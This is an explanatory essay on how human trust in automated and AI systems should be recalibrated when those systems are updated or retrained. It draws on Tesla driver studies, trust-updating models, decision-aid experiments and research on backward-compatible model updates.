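# Keeping human trust in step with automation that learns

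## What it means for trust to fit a system that learns

People who use an automated system learn from experience when they can rely on it. A pilot learns which approaches the autopilot flies well, and a clerk learns which forms the scanner misreads. In human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, researchers call the match between a person's trust and the machine's real abilities *calibration*, and they have written about it since the 1980s. The match is harder to keep when the machine changes, either because its makers retrain or update it or because it keeps learning while people use it. What a person has learned then describes an earlier version of the system, and they have to revise their trust up or down, which is called *recalibration*.

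Tesla owners face this problem when their car's software is updated. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 17 users of Full Self-Driving, driver-assistance software that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver must keep watching the road. One of them, a 48-year-old software engineer with more than three years of experience, thought the car drove much better than its owner did, but still had to "restart" trust after each update and work out again what the car could and could not do. The engineer's earlier trust rested on years of driving and fitted the software the car ran at the time. The researchers also stopped recruiting at 17 partly because updates over the months of the study could have left participants talking about different systems.

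### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on why people rely on machines too much or too little, gives a widely used definition of trust. It defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent (a machine or another person) will help achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Both conditions are necessary, so people don't need to trust a calculator if they check every sum or if a wrong answer would do no harm.

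*Trustworthiness* is how well the system performs and keeps within its bounds, whatever anyone believes about it. *Reliance* is how the person uses the system's output, whether by accepting it, checking it or overriding it. Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. Whether trust leads to reliance also depends on workload, the operator's confidence in their own skill, and whether switching the machine on is worth the effort.

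In *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, a survey of 96 studies, Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) note that some writers use "trust" only for relationships in which a failure feels like betrayal, and speak of "reliance" on objects instead. Lee and See's definition does not require the machine to have intentions, so it is more practical for software.

Trust, reliance and the system itself can each change while the other two stay the same. Reliance often does. In *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) analysed interviews with 103 Tesla users about when they switched the automation off. Some did so when they were too tired to want to supervise the car, some when they were in a hurry, and some because they felt like driving a mountain road themselves. None of these reasons requires a lower opinion of the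 software, which had not changed.

Trust can also change while the system's capability and a person's reliance on it stay about the same. Mukherjee and colleagues interviewed a driver whose car drove perfectly through a storm so heavy that the road was barely visible. A drive like that can raise trust a good deal, even though the car was just as capable the day before. This driver also had little room to rely on the car more, having driven only about one mile of a 600-mile trip by hand.

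When an update installs overnight and the owner drives off as usual the next morning, the car's trustworthiness may have changed while the owner's trust has not. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) describes an incident after Tesla released a new beta version of Full Self-Driving in September 2023. One driver's car swerved towards the median at high speed on a highway, and the driver had to take over to avoid a crash. Until then, the driver presumably trusted the new version as much as the old one.

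Accurate trust in a machine does not settle how much to rely on it, because that decision also depends on other things. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies report on research needs for military teams of people and AI systems, quotes a passage in which Chiou and Lee point out that a person may do well to rely on a machine that is worse at the task than they are, because it frees their attention for something more important.

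### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See draw calibration as a graph, with the system's trustworthiness on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust that matches trustworthiness lies on the diagonal. Above the diagonal is *overtrust*, more trust than the system warrants, and below it is *undertrust*. A rise in trust is therefore an improvement only for someone who was below the line. Wischnewski and colleagues left out of their survey any study that measured trust without also specifying what the system could do, since a measure of trust alone doesn't show whether that trust matches the system's trustworthiness. If the system learns, somebody has to reassess what it can do after each change.

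Two people's trust can be equally well calibrated overall but differ greatly in detail, which Lee and See describe with two further terms. *Resolution* is how finely trust follows differences in capability, and it is poor when large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. With high functional specificity, a driver trusts the lane keeping and the lane changing to different degrees. With high temporal specificity, the driver's trust follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability as well as long-term ones.

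Suppose that software sorts insurance claims, of which 80 per cent are routine and 20 per cent come with foreign documents. It sorts 98 per cent of the routine claims correctly and 60 per cent of the foreign ones, or 90.4 per cent overall. A senior clerk expects exactly those figures. A junior clerk expects 92 per cent on routine claims and 82 per cent on foreign ones, which makes 90 per cent overall. The junior clerk is nearly right about the overall accuracy and knows which claims are harder, but expects a gap of 10 points between the two kinds when the real gap is 38. The junior clerk's trust therefore has poor resolution, and the clerk will let through many foreign claims that somebody should have checked.

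Now the makers retrain the software. It sorts 93 per cent of routine claims and 80 per cent of foreign ones correctly, and the overall figure is still 90.4 per cent. The senior clerk now overtrusts it by 5 points on routine claims and undertrusts it by 20 points on foreign ones. The junior clerk has learned nothing but is, by chance, within two points on both. A person's working beliefs about when a system succeeds and when it fails are their *mental model* of it, and the more detailed the mental model, the more of it retraining can put out of date. Here the retraining moved the *error boundary*, the line between the kinds of case a system gets right and the kinds it gets wrong. An overall accuracy figure in the release notes would not have shown the senior clerk this change.

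The senior clerk's kind of knowledge also takes work to acquire, because what a person finds difficult is a poor guide to what a machine finds difficult. *Evaluating the Reliability of Tesla Model 3 Driver Assist Functions* (Bauchwitz and Cummings, 2020) reports tests of three cars in four situations. A car could do best in the most demanding situation, extreme curves with a driver who ignored requests to take over, and worst in seemingly simpler ones, such as detecting that it was leaving its lane. Three cars and one test driver make a small sample, but they are enough to show that a driver who sees a car handle curves well cannot safely assume it will detect a lane departure.

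Drivers tend to build their trust piece by piece. A Tesla user in *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception of Partially Automated Driving* (2024) described having to get used to lane changes and motorway ramps after one software upgrade, and then to city traffic after joining the beta programme. Another, in Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews, kept tight control of the software in crowded parts of New York City because it might cope there but had not been tested enough. These drivers' trust was functionally specific, and it sensibly allowed for what they did not yet know.

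### What ill-fitting trust costs

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two kinds of behaviour that often go with ill-fitting trust. *Misuse* is overreliance, where people stop monitoring the machine properly or let it bias their decisions. *Disuse* is neglect or underuse of a machine that could have helped. Overtrust and undertrust are attitudes, and they do not always lead to these behaviours. Lee and See use the word "distrust", but "undertrust" is safer because the National Academies cite evidence that distrust is related to trust but separate from it, rather than just the low end of the same scale.

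Misuse causes the more spectacular accidents. In one case that Lee and See collect, the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem on a smaller scale, automation bias, in which an operator relies on the machine's recommendation instead of staying vigilant and accepts a wrong one without scrutiny.

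The benefits lost through disuse usually go unseen. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Parasuraman and Riley trace a good deal of disuse to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the alarming condition is. Suppose that a fault is present in one check out of 1,000, and that an alarm catches 99 per cent of faults but also goes off in 1 per cent of healthy cases. In 100,000 checks there will be 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Only about one alarm in eleven is real, so staff have good reason to doubt any single alarm. Lebiere and colleagues mention health care workers in anaesthesia who took many alarms to be false and ignored them, at the risk of ignoring a real one.

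Suppose that retraining then cuts the false alarms tenfold, so that half of all alarms are real. The staff's habit of dismissing alarms, which they learned from experience, is now undertrust. An operator who has stopped checking alarms also gathers no evidence that they have improved. One driver in Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews got around this problem by testing every new release on the same stretches of road. If the car did something really bad there a few times, the driver left the software off until the next update and then tested again.

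It can be hard to tell from outside whether switching a system off counts as disuse. After Tesla dropped radar and relied on cameras only, another driver's car braked suddenly for no reason so often that they stopped using the automation unless the road around them was empty. Nordhoff and De Winter reserve the word "disuse" for cases in which using the automation would have been better for performance and safety. That may well not have been true for this driver when other cars were close behind.

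### The ways in which a system changes

Here, *learning automation* means any automated system whose behaviour changes after deployment. It covers four kinds of change, which differ in how much warning the user gets.

A system that *learns in use* adjusts itself as it works, as a robot arm might adjust its grip each time it drops a part. These changes have no release date or version number, and the system may differ slightly between morning and afternoon. In *periodic retraining*, the makers train the same model again on newer data, as they might do every month for a fraud detector. The model changes in steps, on dates the makers know even if the users do not.

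*Replacement* means changing the model while keeping the same interface. Mohanty and colleagues compared two Microsoft face recognition models, released in 2017 and 2021, for identifying people in American Civil War photographs. With the same settings, the older model returned an average of 378 candidates per search and the newer one returned 20. The newer model also ranked the correct matches higher, with an average precision of 0.79 compared with 0.41 for the older one.

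With *personalisation*, the system fits itself to one user. In Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews, a Tesla driver wanted to show the car once how to back into the driveway and have it repeat the manoeuvre. But people also learn about a machine from each other, and personalisation makes this harder. Ten of the 17 drivers in Mukherjee and colleagues' study named YouTube as a source of information. Another owner's video is evidence about your car while both cars run the same software, but it becomes much weaker evidence once each car has adapted to its owner.

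The four kinds can combine, since a system may personalise itself by learning in use. *Adaptive automation* is different from all four. It shifts tasks between person and machine, which the National Academies discuss as flexible autonomy. When a cockpit system takes over the radio because the pilot is busy, the pilot needs to know who is doing what, but the system handles the radio no better or worse than it did before.

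The other related case is a fixed system in a changing world. The National Academies use the term *concept drift* for situations that have come to differ from the ones an AI system was trained for. A face recognition model from 2017 would have had to process far more masked faces in 2020 than its makers had in mind. It would have become less trustworthy even though its software had not changed. Users have to recalibrate their trust in this case too, but a promise to freeze the software would not help them.

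### The argument for continual recalibration

People who work with automation that learns might have to keep revising their trust for as long as they use it, because their reliance on a system should match how trustworthy it is now. Learning changes the system's trustworthiness, and experience from before the change does not reveal how it has changed.

Chiou and Lee's point about attention qualifies the first claim, because reliance should depend on more than trustworthiness. The second holds to very different degrees for different users, since an update may not affect the cases a particular user depends on. Mohanty and colleagues tested the third directly by having 252 people each carry out eight searches for matches to Civil War portraits. For each search, the software picked the old or the new face recognition model at random. From the second search on, people judged whether the model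 was the same as the time before, with the number of results for both searches shown on screen. They were right in 48.87 per cent of 1,764 judgements, which is close to chance. They noticed 57 per cent of the real changes, but they also reported a change in 62 per cent of the cases where there was none.

This is strong evidence about newcomers but weaker evidence about experienced users. The participants had no history with either model, and they saw a different portrait almost every time, so they could easily attribute a long or short list of results to the portrait. A driver on the same commute for three years has a far better baseline for noticing a change. The participants also correctly rated the newer model as more accurate, even though they did not know which model they had used and could not tell when it had changed.

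The third claim therefore holds only in a narrower form. Experience with the old version can't alert a person to the change, though experience with the new version can gradually reveal it. How quickly this happens depends on how much weight the person gives each surprise. One Tesla driver in Mukherjee and colleagues' study said that the car took familiar intersections exactly the same way 98 times out of 100, then unexpectedly did something else. A driver can't tell from such a manoeuvre whether the car's behaviour has just changed or whether it has always gone wrong twice in a hundred times.

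## How people revise their trust from experience

How far the driver should lower their trust after one odd manoeuvre depends on how much the earlier drives still count. A person might keep a running tally of the system's successes and failures, so that every drive counts equally. Or they might keep only a current estimate and correct it a little after each drive, so that old drives gradually stop counting. Researchers have written both habits as formulas in which trust is a number between 0 and 1, roughly the expected chance that the system will get the next case right. This is simpler than the attitude that Lee and See define, but the formulas still show how long trust takes to adjust to a system that has changed.

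### Keeping a tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person who keeps a tally of a robot's results. The person's trust rests on two numbers, α for the evidence in the robot's favour and β for the evidence against it. Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. Trust is α's share of the total:

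trust = α / (α + β)

In this model, trust follows a *Beta distribution*, a curve that spreads probability over the values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its mean. The curve narrows as α and β grow. The starting values of α and β represent what the person expects before the first trial. Starting values of 8 and 2 give a trust of 0.8 that a few failures can shift, while 80 and 20 give the same trust but the same failures shift it less.

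In the simplest version, the person starts with no expectations, each result adds 1 to a count of successes or failures, and trust is the share of successes. Someone who has seen 160 successes in 200 trials then has a trust of 0.80, and one more failure lowers it to 160/201, or 0.796. A failure lowers trust more when the person has seen fewer trials. After eight successes in ten trials, trust is also 0.80, but one more failure lowers it to 8/11, or 0.727.

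### Correcting by a fixed fraction

The other habit goes by the name of the *Rescorla-Wagner rule*, which comes from a 1972 theory of Pavlovian conditioning. After each trial the person compares the result (1 for a success, 0 for a failure) with their estimate. The difference is the *prediction error*, and they correct the estimate by a fixed fraction of it, the *learning rate*:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

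With an estimate of 0.80 and a learning rate of 0.1, a failure lowers the estimate to 0.72 and a success raises it to 0.82. These changes are the same after ten trials as after ten thousand. Each new trial also reduces the weight of every earlier one by a tenth, so a result from 22 trials ago has about a tenth of its original weight.

Keeping a tally follows the same formula, except that the learning rate shrinks with experience. After *n* trials, one more result moves a simple average by 1/(*n* + 1) of the prediction error.

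### A drop in reliability, worked through

Suppose a system has succeeded in 160 of its first 200 trials, and an unannounced update then lowers its reliability from 80 to 60 per cent. After *n* more trials, a person who judges reliability by a tally of all trials will, on average, estimate it at (160 + 0.6*n*) / (200 + *n*). This estimate takes 600 trials to fall to 65 per cent, so the person overtrusts the system by at least five points throughout that time. The delay grows in proportion to experience, so someone who had seen 2,000 trials before the update would need another 6,000.

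A person with a learning rate of 0.1 adjusts much faster. Their estimate starts 20 points too high, and on average the gap shrinks by a tenth with every trial, so it falls below five points after 14 trials. But the estimate keeps fluctuating around 60 per cent with a standard deviation of about 11 points, so it will often stand at 50 or 70 per cent while the system stays the same. Before the update, the standard deviation was about 9 points. A fall in the estimate from 80 to 65 per cent could therefore reflect a real change in the system or a run of bad luck. The Tesla driver has the same difficulty in interpreting the odd manoeuvre.

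Other learning rates strike the balance differently:

| How the person revises | Trials until the estimate averages 65% or less | Standard deviation once settled |
|---|---|---|
| Tally with 200 earlier trials | 600 | under 0.02, and still shrinking |
| Learning rate 0.02 | 69 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 14 | 0.11 |
| Learning rate 0.3 | 4 | 0.21 |

Faster revision always makes an estimate less steady, so the right rate depends on how often the system changes and by how much. A person who knows that an update has just happened can do better than any fixed rate. They can keep their estimate of 80 per cent but treat it as if it came from 8 successes in 10 trials instead of 160 in 200. The estimate then falls to 65 per cent after 30 new trials and steadies as results accumulate. The software engineer who had to "restart" trust after each Tesla update was doing something like this.

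People who trust automation more for some kinds of case than others take longer to revise that trust, because each kind supplies only some of the evidence. The clerk in the insurance example keeps a separate estimate for claims with foreign documents, which made the clerk's trust more accurate before the retraining. Only one claim in five has foreign documents, so the clerk now has to process about 70 claims to see 14 that can help update that estimate.

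### How trust moves in experiments

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes three regularities in how trust changes with use. *Continuity* means trust at one moment depends heavily on trust the moment before. *Negativity bias* means a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. *Stabilisation* means an average person's trust settles as they keep using the same automation.

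Their own experiment tested how 75 people reacted to single successes and failures. The participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing about famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials they chose which of two pictures they had seen, received a suggestion from a decision aid, and gave a final answer. They then learned whether that answer was right and rated their trust in the aid on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the group, the aid was right 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the time.

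Correct advice raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, and wrong advice lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of negativity bias, but a person without this bias would show a similar pattern. If someone expects an aid to be right 80 per cent of the time, a success is a prediction error of 0.2 and a failure is one of 0.8. If they then adjust their trust in proportion to the error, giving successes and failures equal weight, it will fall four times as much after a failure as it rises after a success. In the two comparisons where only the aid's advice differed, the falls were about 2.6 and 3.1 times as large as the rises. The comparison is rough because a trust slider is not a probability scale, but a larger fall after a failure can be the right response to a more surprising result.

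Guo and Yang's model is a better test of negativity bias because it accounts for surprise and separately estimates how much each success adds to α and each failure adds to β. They fitted it to 39 people who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' pictures for threats. Failures had the larger weight for most but not all participants, so a true negativity bias may be common.

Where people weigh failures more heavily than successes, the effect on their trust lasts. To illustrate their model, Guo and Yang give a failure a weight of 50 and a success a weight of 20. With these weights, trust in a system that is right 80 per cent of the time settles at about 0.62. If trust is meant to match reliability, someone with these weights will undertrust the system however long they use it.

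People in the picture experiment also adjusted their trust according to whether the advice changed their answer, which had no bearing on how good the aid was. Wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when it talked people out of a correct answer, but by 3.7 when they kept their own. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a mistake and by 1.2 when people had already been right. So a user who catches a new version's errors may lower their trust too little, even though an error they catch is as informative as one they miss. Average trust still rose with the aid's accuracy. After 40 trials, it was 57, 74 and 82 in the groups whose aid was right 70, 80 and 90 per cent of the time.

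The drone data also suggest that trust stabilises, since most people's trust moved about early in the 100 trials and then settled. Guo and Yang predicted each person's trust from the drones' results and occasional trust ratings, using a model that adjusts trust in smaller steps as trials go on. Their predictions missed by about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while two older models, which they adapted to use the same data, missed by 0.10 and 0.14. Guo and Yang attribute this difference partly to the shrinking steps.

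When a system is fixed, people are right to adjust their trust less as they gain experience, because each new result adds little to a large sample of the same behavior. After an update, most of that sample describes the old version, so people need to make large adjustments but have settled into small ones. The drones' reliability never changed, so the experiment did not test whether people keep making small adjustments after an update. Guo and Yang list this as a limitation and call for tests with robots that learn. Unrein (2024) proposes a model that also implies small adjustments after an update, because trust gains inertia the longer a person holds it at one level.

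People also differ in how they revise their trust. Guo and Yang sorted their participants into "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust follows results and then settles, "oscillators", whose trust keeps swinging, and "disbelievers", whose trust stays low whatever the system does. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust. If an update made the system worse, the Bayesian decision makers would at first trust it too much, because their trust had already settled. The disbelievers would keep distrusting the system even if an update improved it.

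### When reliability rises or falls

In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (2024), Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed an aid's reliability while people were using it. Over 300 trials, participants judged which colour was dominant in an image, with a recommendation from the aid. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for another. Trust in the falling system started high and declined, as it should, but trust in the rising system also declined. In a second experiment the aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent, and trust rose. They conclude that trust is hard to rebuild once people have used a system with low reliability, and that people should start using a system only when it is reliable enough.

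A plain tally of results produces something close to this pattern even if a bad start has no special effect. Suppose a person expects 80 per cent reliability and holds that expectation as firmly as if it rested on 50 trials. If reliability then rises in six equal steps from 50 to 100 per cent, the aid is right 225 times out of 300. Trust dips to 63 per cent and ends at 76, below where it began, although the aid is now perfect. If the rise is from 70 to 100 per cent, trust ends at 84. If reliability falls from 100 to 50 per cent, the aid is again right 225 times and trust again ends at 76 per cent, although the aid is now right only half the time. Because a tally ignores the order of results, two systems with the same number of correct results produce the same final trust, even if one is getting better and the other worse. Someone with a learning rate of 0.1 would finish near 100 per cent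 with the improving system and near 50 with the worsening one.

The tally predicts that trust in the improving system will recover in the later trials. If trust was still falling when the aid was almost always right, people must have been doing something other than keeping a tally, such as giving failures extra weight or not noticing that the aid had improved. There may also be a level of accuracy below which people lose trust in a system and above which they gain it. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues put this level at about 70 per cent in an experiment with systems of varying accuracy. That would fit the difference between the groups that started at 50 and at 70 per cent.

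A follow-up study, *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), measured both how people used the advice and how much they said they trusted it. Online participants sorted soil samples shown as blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49. They gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other, changing by ten points every 50 trials. The analysis covered 80 people, 40 in each group, who rated their trust every ten trials.

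This time trust did not change significantly in either group, so the earlier decline in trust with an improving aid did not reappear. But reliance did change. When the aid disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer more often as it improved and less often as it got worse. These changes were small, with a rise of about two percentage points per step as the aid improved and a fall of about three per step as it got worse, and only the difference between the two trends was statistically significant. Over the whole experiment, reliance changed by 10 or 15 points while the aid's reliability changed by 50.

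The accuracy of final answers followed the aid's reliability much more strongly, but this is weak evidence that people noticed changes in reliability. Someone who accepted the aid's advice equally often throughout would still score better as the advice improved. The same objection applies to Rittenberg and colleagues, who used performance as a proxy for reliance.

Holland and colleagues suspect that people lacked the feedback to tell how well they were doing. Without feedback, the main clue to the aid's reliability is how often it agrees with one's own answer, and this is a poor clue in a hard task. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time without help, and their errors are independent of the aid's. They will agree in 50 per cent of trials with an aid that is right half the time, and in 70 per cent with a perfect aid. Each ten-point improvement in the aid's reliability adds only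 two agreements per block of 50 trials, which hardly anyone would notice. For a person who is right 90 per cent of the time, it adds four. This may partly explain why, in Rittenberg and colleagues' experiment, reliability influenced trust more when people were more confident in their own judgement, provided that the confident people really were better at the task.

### Learning what a system's confidence means

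With feedback after every trial, people can revise their expectations quickly. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, asked 200 people to judge whether an AI system was right, using only the confidence it stated. Each of the 50 trials began with one second of moving coloured dots. The system then named the colour with the most dots and gave its confidence, rounded to the nearest ten per cent. Participants judged the answer correct or wrong and at once found out whether they had judged well. The two colours in fact had equal numbers of dots, so looking harder was no help. The system was right half the time in every group, and only the relation between its confidence and its accuracy differed:

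| Group | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | Participants' accuracy, trials 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for an overconfident or underconfident system just as well as they learned to read a standard one. The reversed system was much harder, and at first people did worse than chance with it because they took high confidence as a sign that it was right. In the last 20 trials, 44 per cent of this group were still at or below 60 per cent accuracy, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. A bonus of one cent per correct answer may not have encouraged much effort, but the pay was the same in every group, so low effort alone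 can't explain the difference.

To explain how people learned, Li and Steyvers extended the Rescorla-Wagner rule. They assumed that a person translates the system's stated confidence into an expected accuracy using two numbers. *Baseline trust* raises or lowers the expected accuracy at every level of confidence. *Confidence sensitivity* sets how much a higher stated confidence raises it, and is negative for someone who takes high confidence as a bad sign. The calculation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

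log-odds of expected accuracy = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of stated confidence

After each trial, people use the prediction error to correct both numbers. Sensitivity changes most when the stated confidence was far from 50 per cent, so people adjust how they read the signal more after an error at 90 per cent confidence than after one at 60 per cent.

Baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9 with the overconfident system and rose from 0.57 to 2.5 with the underconfident one. People revised their baseline trust in the overconfident system faster after errors (a learning rate of 0.46) than after correct answers (0.29), but with the underconfident system they revised it faster after correct answers (0.51) than after errors (0.14). These rates qualify the idea of a general negativity bias, because people gave more weight to whichever kind of result was more informative.

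The people who failed with the reversed system stopped reading high confidence as a good sign but did not learn to read it as a bad one. Their sensitivity to the system's confidence began positive, like everyone else's, and ended at about zero (0.01), while that of the successful learners reached −2.15. An update that reverses a familiar signal could leave many users ignoring information that would still help them.

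Adjusting to the system in the experiment was easier than adjusting to most real updates, however. A driver or a clerk may find out late or never whether the system was right. The relation between confidence and accuracy also stayed the same for all 50 trials, so nobody had to unlearn what they had learned earlier from the same system. Someone who has used a standard system for months might take longer to notice a reversal because their trust has settled, or might notice it sooner because they have had practice with the signal. Li and Steyvers' results don't show which is more likely.

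### Beliefs that do not move

When people's average trust changes gradually, each person may be learning gradually, or some people may be revising their beliefs while others are not. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, used data from their earlier experiment to distinguish these possibilities. In that experiment, 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. In every trial they saw the system's answer, decided whether to use it, learned whether it was right, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they thought the system was to be right in future.

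In 67.3 per cent of the 7,200 trials, the stated belief did not change at all. The earlier analysis had compared people's changes with those of an ideal tally-keeper and found that people moved in the right direction but only about half as far, with a slope of 0.494, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the trials in which the belief changed, the slope was 0.949. Selecting those trials is bound to raise the slope, and they do not claim that people are nearly ideal learners. But people usually left their answer unchanged, rather than always revising it by half the proper amount as the average had suggested.

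Biswas and colleagues use this to separate three ways in which calibration can fail. A person's belief may not change when the evidence warrants it, it may change in the right direction but too little, or it may change appropriately while the person relies on the system exactly as before. For example, a system may become worse after an update. If the operator's belief has not changed at all, more examples of the same errors may not help, and a summary of the system's recent record might be more effective. If the belief has changed too little, further examples may be enough. If the operator already knows that the system has become worse but still accepts its output out of habit, more evidence of its errors does not address the problem.

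People changed their beliefs more often when a result was far from what they expected. A user may therefore ignore a run of small surprises that together would justify a large revision, which is a particular risk when a system changes gradually. Some people never changed their stated belief during the 30 trials, although their feedback was no less surprising than the others'. Their belief was on average 29.5 points away from the system's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. Among everyone else, the gap narrowed from 30.5 points to 21.1.

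Biswas and colleagues caution that people's beliefs may change even when their answers do not, because they may round to the nearest ten or not bother to move a slider by two points. The same doubt applies to Holland and colleagues' experiment, where reliance changed slightly but reported trust did not. Participants may have sensed the change in the aid without recording it on the scale, or they may have responded to individual recommendations without forming a new opinion of the aid.

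## When a better version makes the team worse

After an update, people whose trust is still based on the old version keep checking the cases where it failed. If the new version fails in other cases, they can miss more errors than before, even though the system makes fewer. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) proposed a way to measure this risk and a retraining method that reduces it.

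The workshop version of their paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital after discharge. She enrols those patients in a support programme, which is costly but makes a return less likely. The system is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developers then replace it with a version that is 98 per cent accurate but, unknown to her, makes new mistakes on elderly patients.

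In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 400 are elderly. The doctor checks every prediction about the younger patients and catches every error, but accepts every prediction about the elderly ones.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 600 younger patients, whom she checks | 50 | 0 |
| Errors on 400 elderly patients, whom she does not check | 0 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 98% |
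| Errors that nobody catches | 0 | 20 |

The doctor now makes 600 checks that find no errors, while 20 errors get past her. If she knew the new error boundary, she could check the 400 elderly patients instead and catch every error with 200 fewer checks than before. The new version is therefore better for someone who understands it.

She may take a long time to understand it, because she sees only some of the errors. If the system wrongly predicts that an elderly patient will stay well, she learns of the error when the patient returns. If it wrongly predicts a return, she enrols the patient in the programme. When that patient stays well, she can't tell whether the prediction was wrong or the programme worked.

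### What an average score hides

The change in accuracy is the number of newly right cases minus the number of newly wrong ones, divided by all cases. Here the update corrects 50 errors and introduces 20, a net gain of 30 in 1,000, or three percentage points. An update that corrected 30 errors and introduced none would produce the same gain without disturbing the doctor's habits. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody can work out how many right answers an update has lost from the accuracy before and after it. Developers have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the answers one by one.

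Bansal and colleagues borrowed a term from software engineering, where an update is *backward compatible* if older programs still work with it. They call an update to an AI system *locally compatible* with a user if the new version is right in every case where the old version was right and the user trusted it. An update is *globally compatible* if the new version is right in every case where the old one was, whether or not anyone trusted it. A globally compatible update is therefore locally compatible for every user, which helps developers who can't track what each user believes.

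Few updates are perfectly compatible, so Bansal and colleagues also define a score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

In the doctor's case, this score is 930/950, or about 98 per cent. Though high, it is the lowest possible for two versions with these accuracies, because all 20 of the new version's errors are ones the old version didn't make. For elderly patients alone, the score is 380/400, or 95 per cent. A developer needs this second figure to tell whether an update will hurt this doctor, and to calculate it they have to know which patients she no longer checks.

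### Training against new errors

A classifier usually learns by minimising a *loss*, a number that grows as the model assigns less probability to the right answer. The standard loss takes no account of the previous version, so retraining can exchange old errors for new ones without any penalty. Bansal and colleagues add a second term, which they call *dissonance*:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

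Dissonance equals the ordinary loss in cases that the old version got right, and zero in all others. Training adds λ times the dissonance to the ordinary loss, so each case that the old version got right counts 1 + λ times and every other case counts once. If the new model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, the ordinary loss is 0.51. With λ set to 1, the total loss is 1.02 if the old version was right and 0.51 if it was wrong.

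A larger λ produces fewer new errors but puts relatively less weight on correcting old ones. In tests on three datasets, Bansal and colleagues found that compatibility could at first rise with little loss of accuracy, but that high compatibility could reduce accuracy considerably. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* (2019), a plain-language account of the research, recommends that engineers plot accuracy against compatibility for different values of λ and choose a point on the curve.

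Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either everywhere or only where the old one was right. Both methods did worse than penalising new errors, because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were poorly calibrated. Imitating it everywhere also makes the new model more likely to repeat the old one's mistakes.

### The game experiment

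To test how updates affect people, Bansal and colleagues hired online workers to play a game in which they labelled objects as defective or not, with advice from an AI system named Marvin. The true labels were random, so players could not learn to do the task themselves. They could learn only where Marvin failed, for example on every blue square object. In each round a player either accepted Marvin's advice or paid for a perfect answer. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents, and buying the perfect answer netted nothing. Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first, so always accepting its advice would also earn nothing on average.

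The game lasted 150 rounds. At round 75, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85 per cent in one of three ways. In one group, the error boundary stayed the same. Another group received a compatible update, after which Marvin might fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. The last group received an incompatible update, after which Marvin made errors on objects it used to get right.

Compatible updates improved the team's results. After the incompatible update, players did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn a new error boundary. Their results then stabilised again.

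The pay scheme makes this result more likely. A player who knew exactly where Marvin failed would earn 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Over the remaining 75 rounds, the better version was worth at most 15 cents to that player, less than the cost of accepting one wrong answer. Someone who accepted five wrong answers while relearning would lose 80 cents and need 400 rounds to win it back. The experiment shows that a more accurate system can make a team worse for a while. How long this lasts elsewhere depends on how much harm an error does, how much better the new version is, and how fast people relearn. If updates arrive before people have made up their losses from the last one, they may never benefit from the improvements.

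### Tests on classifiers

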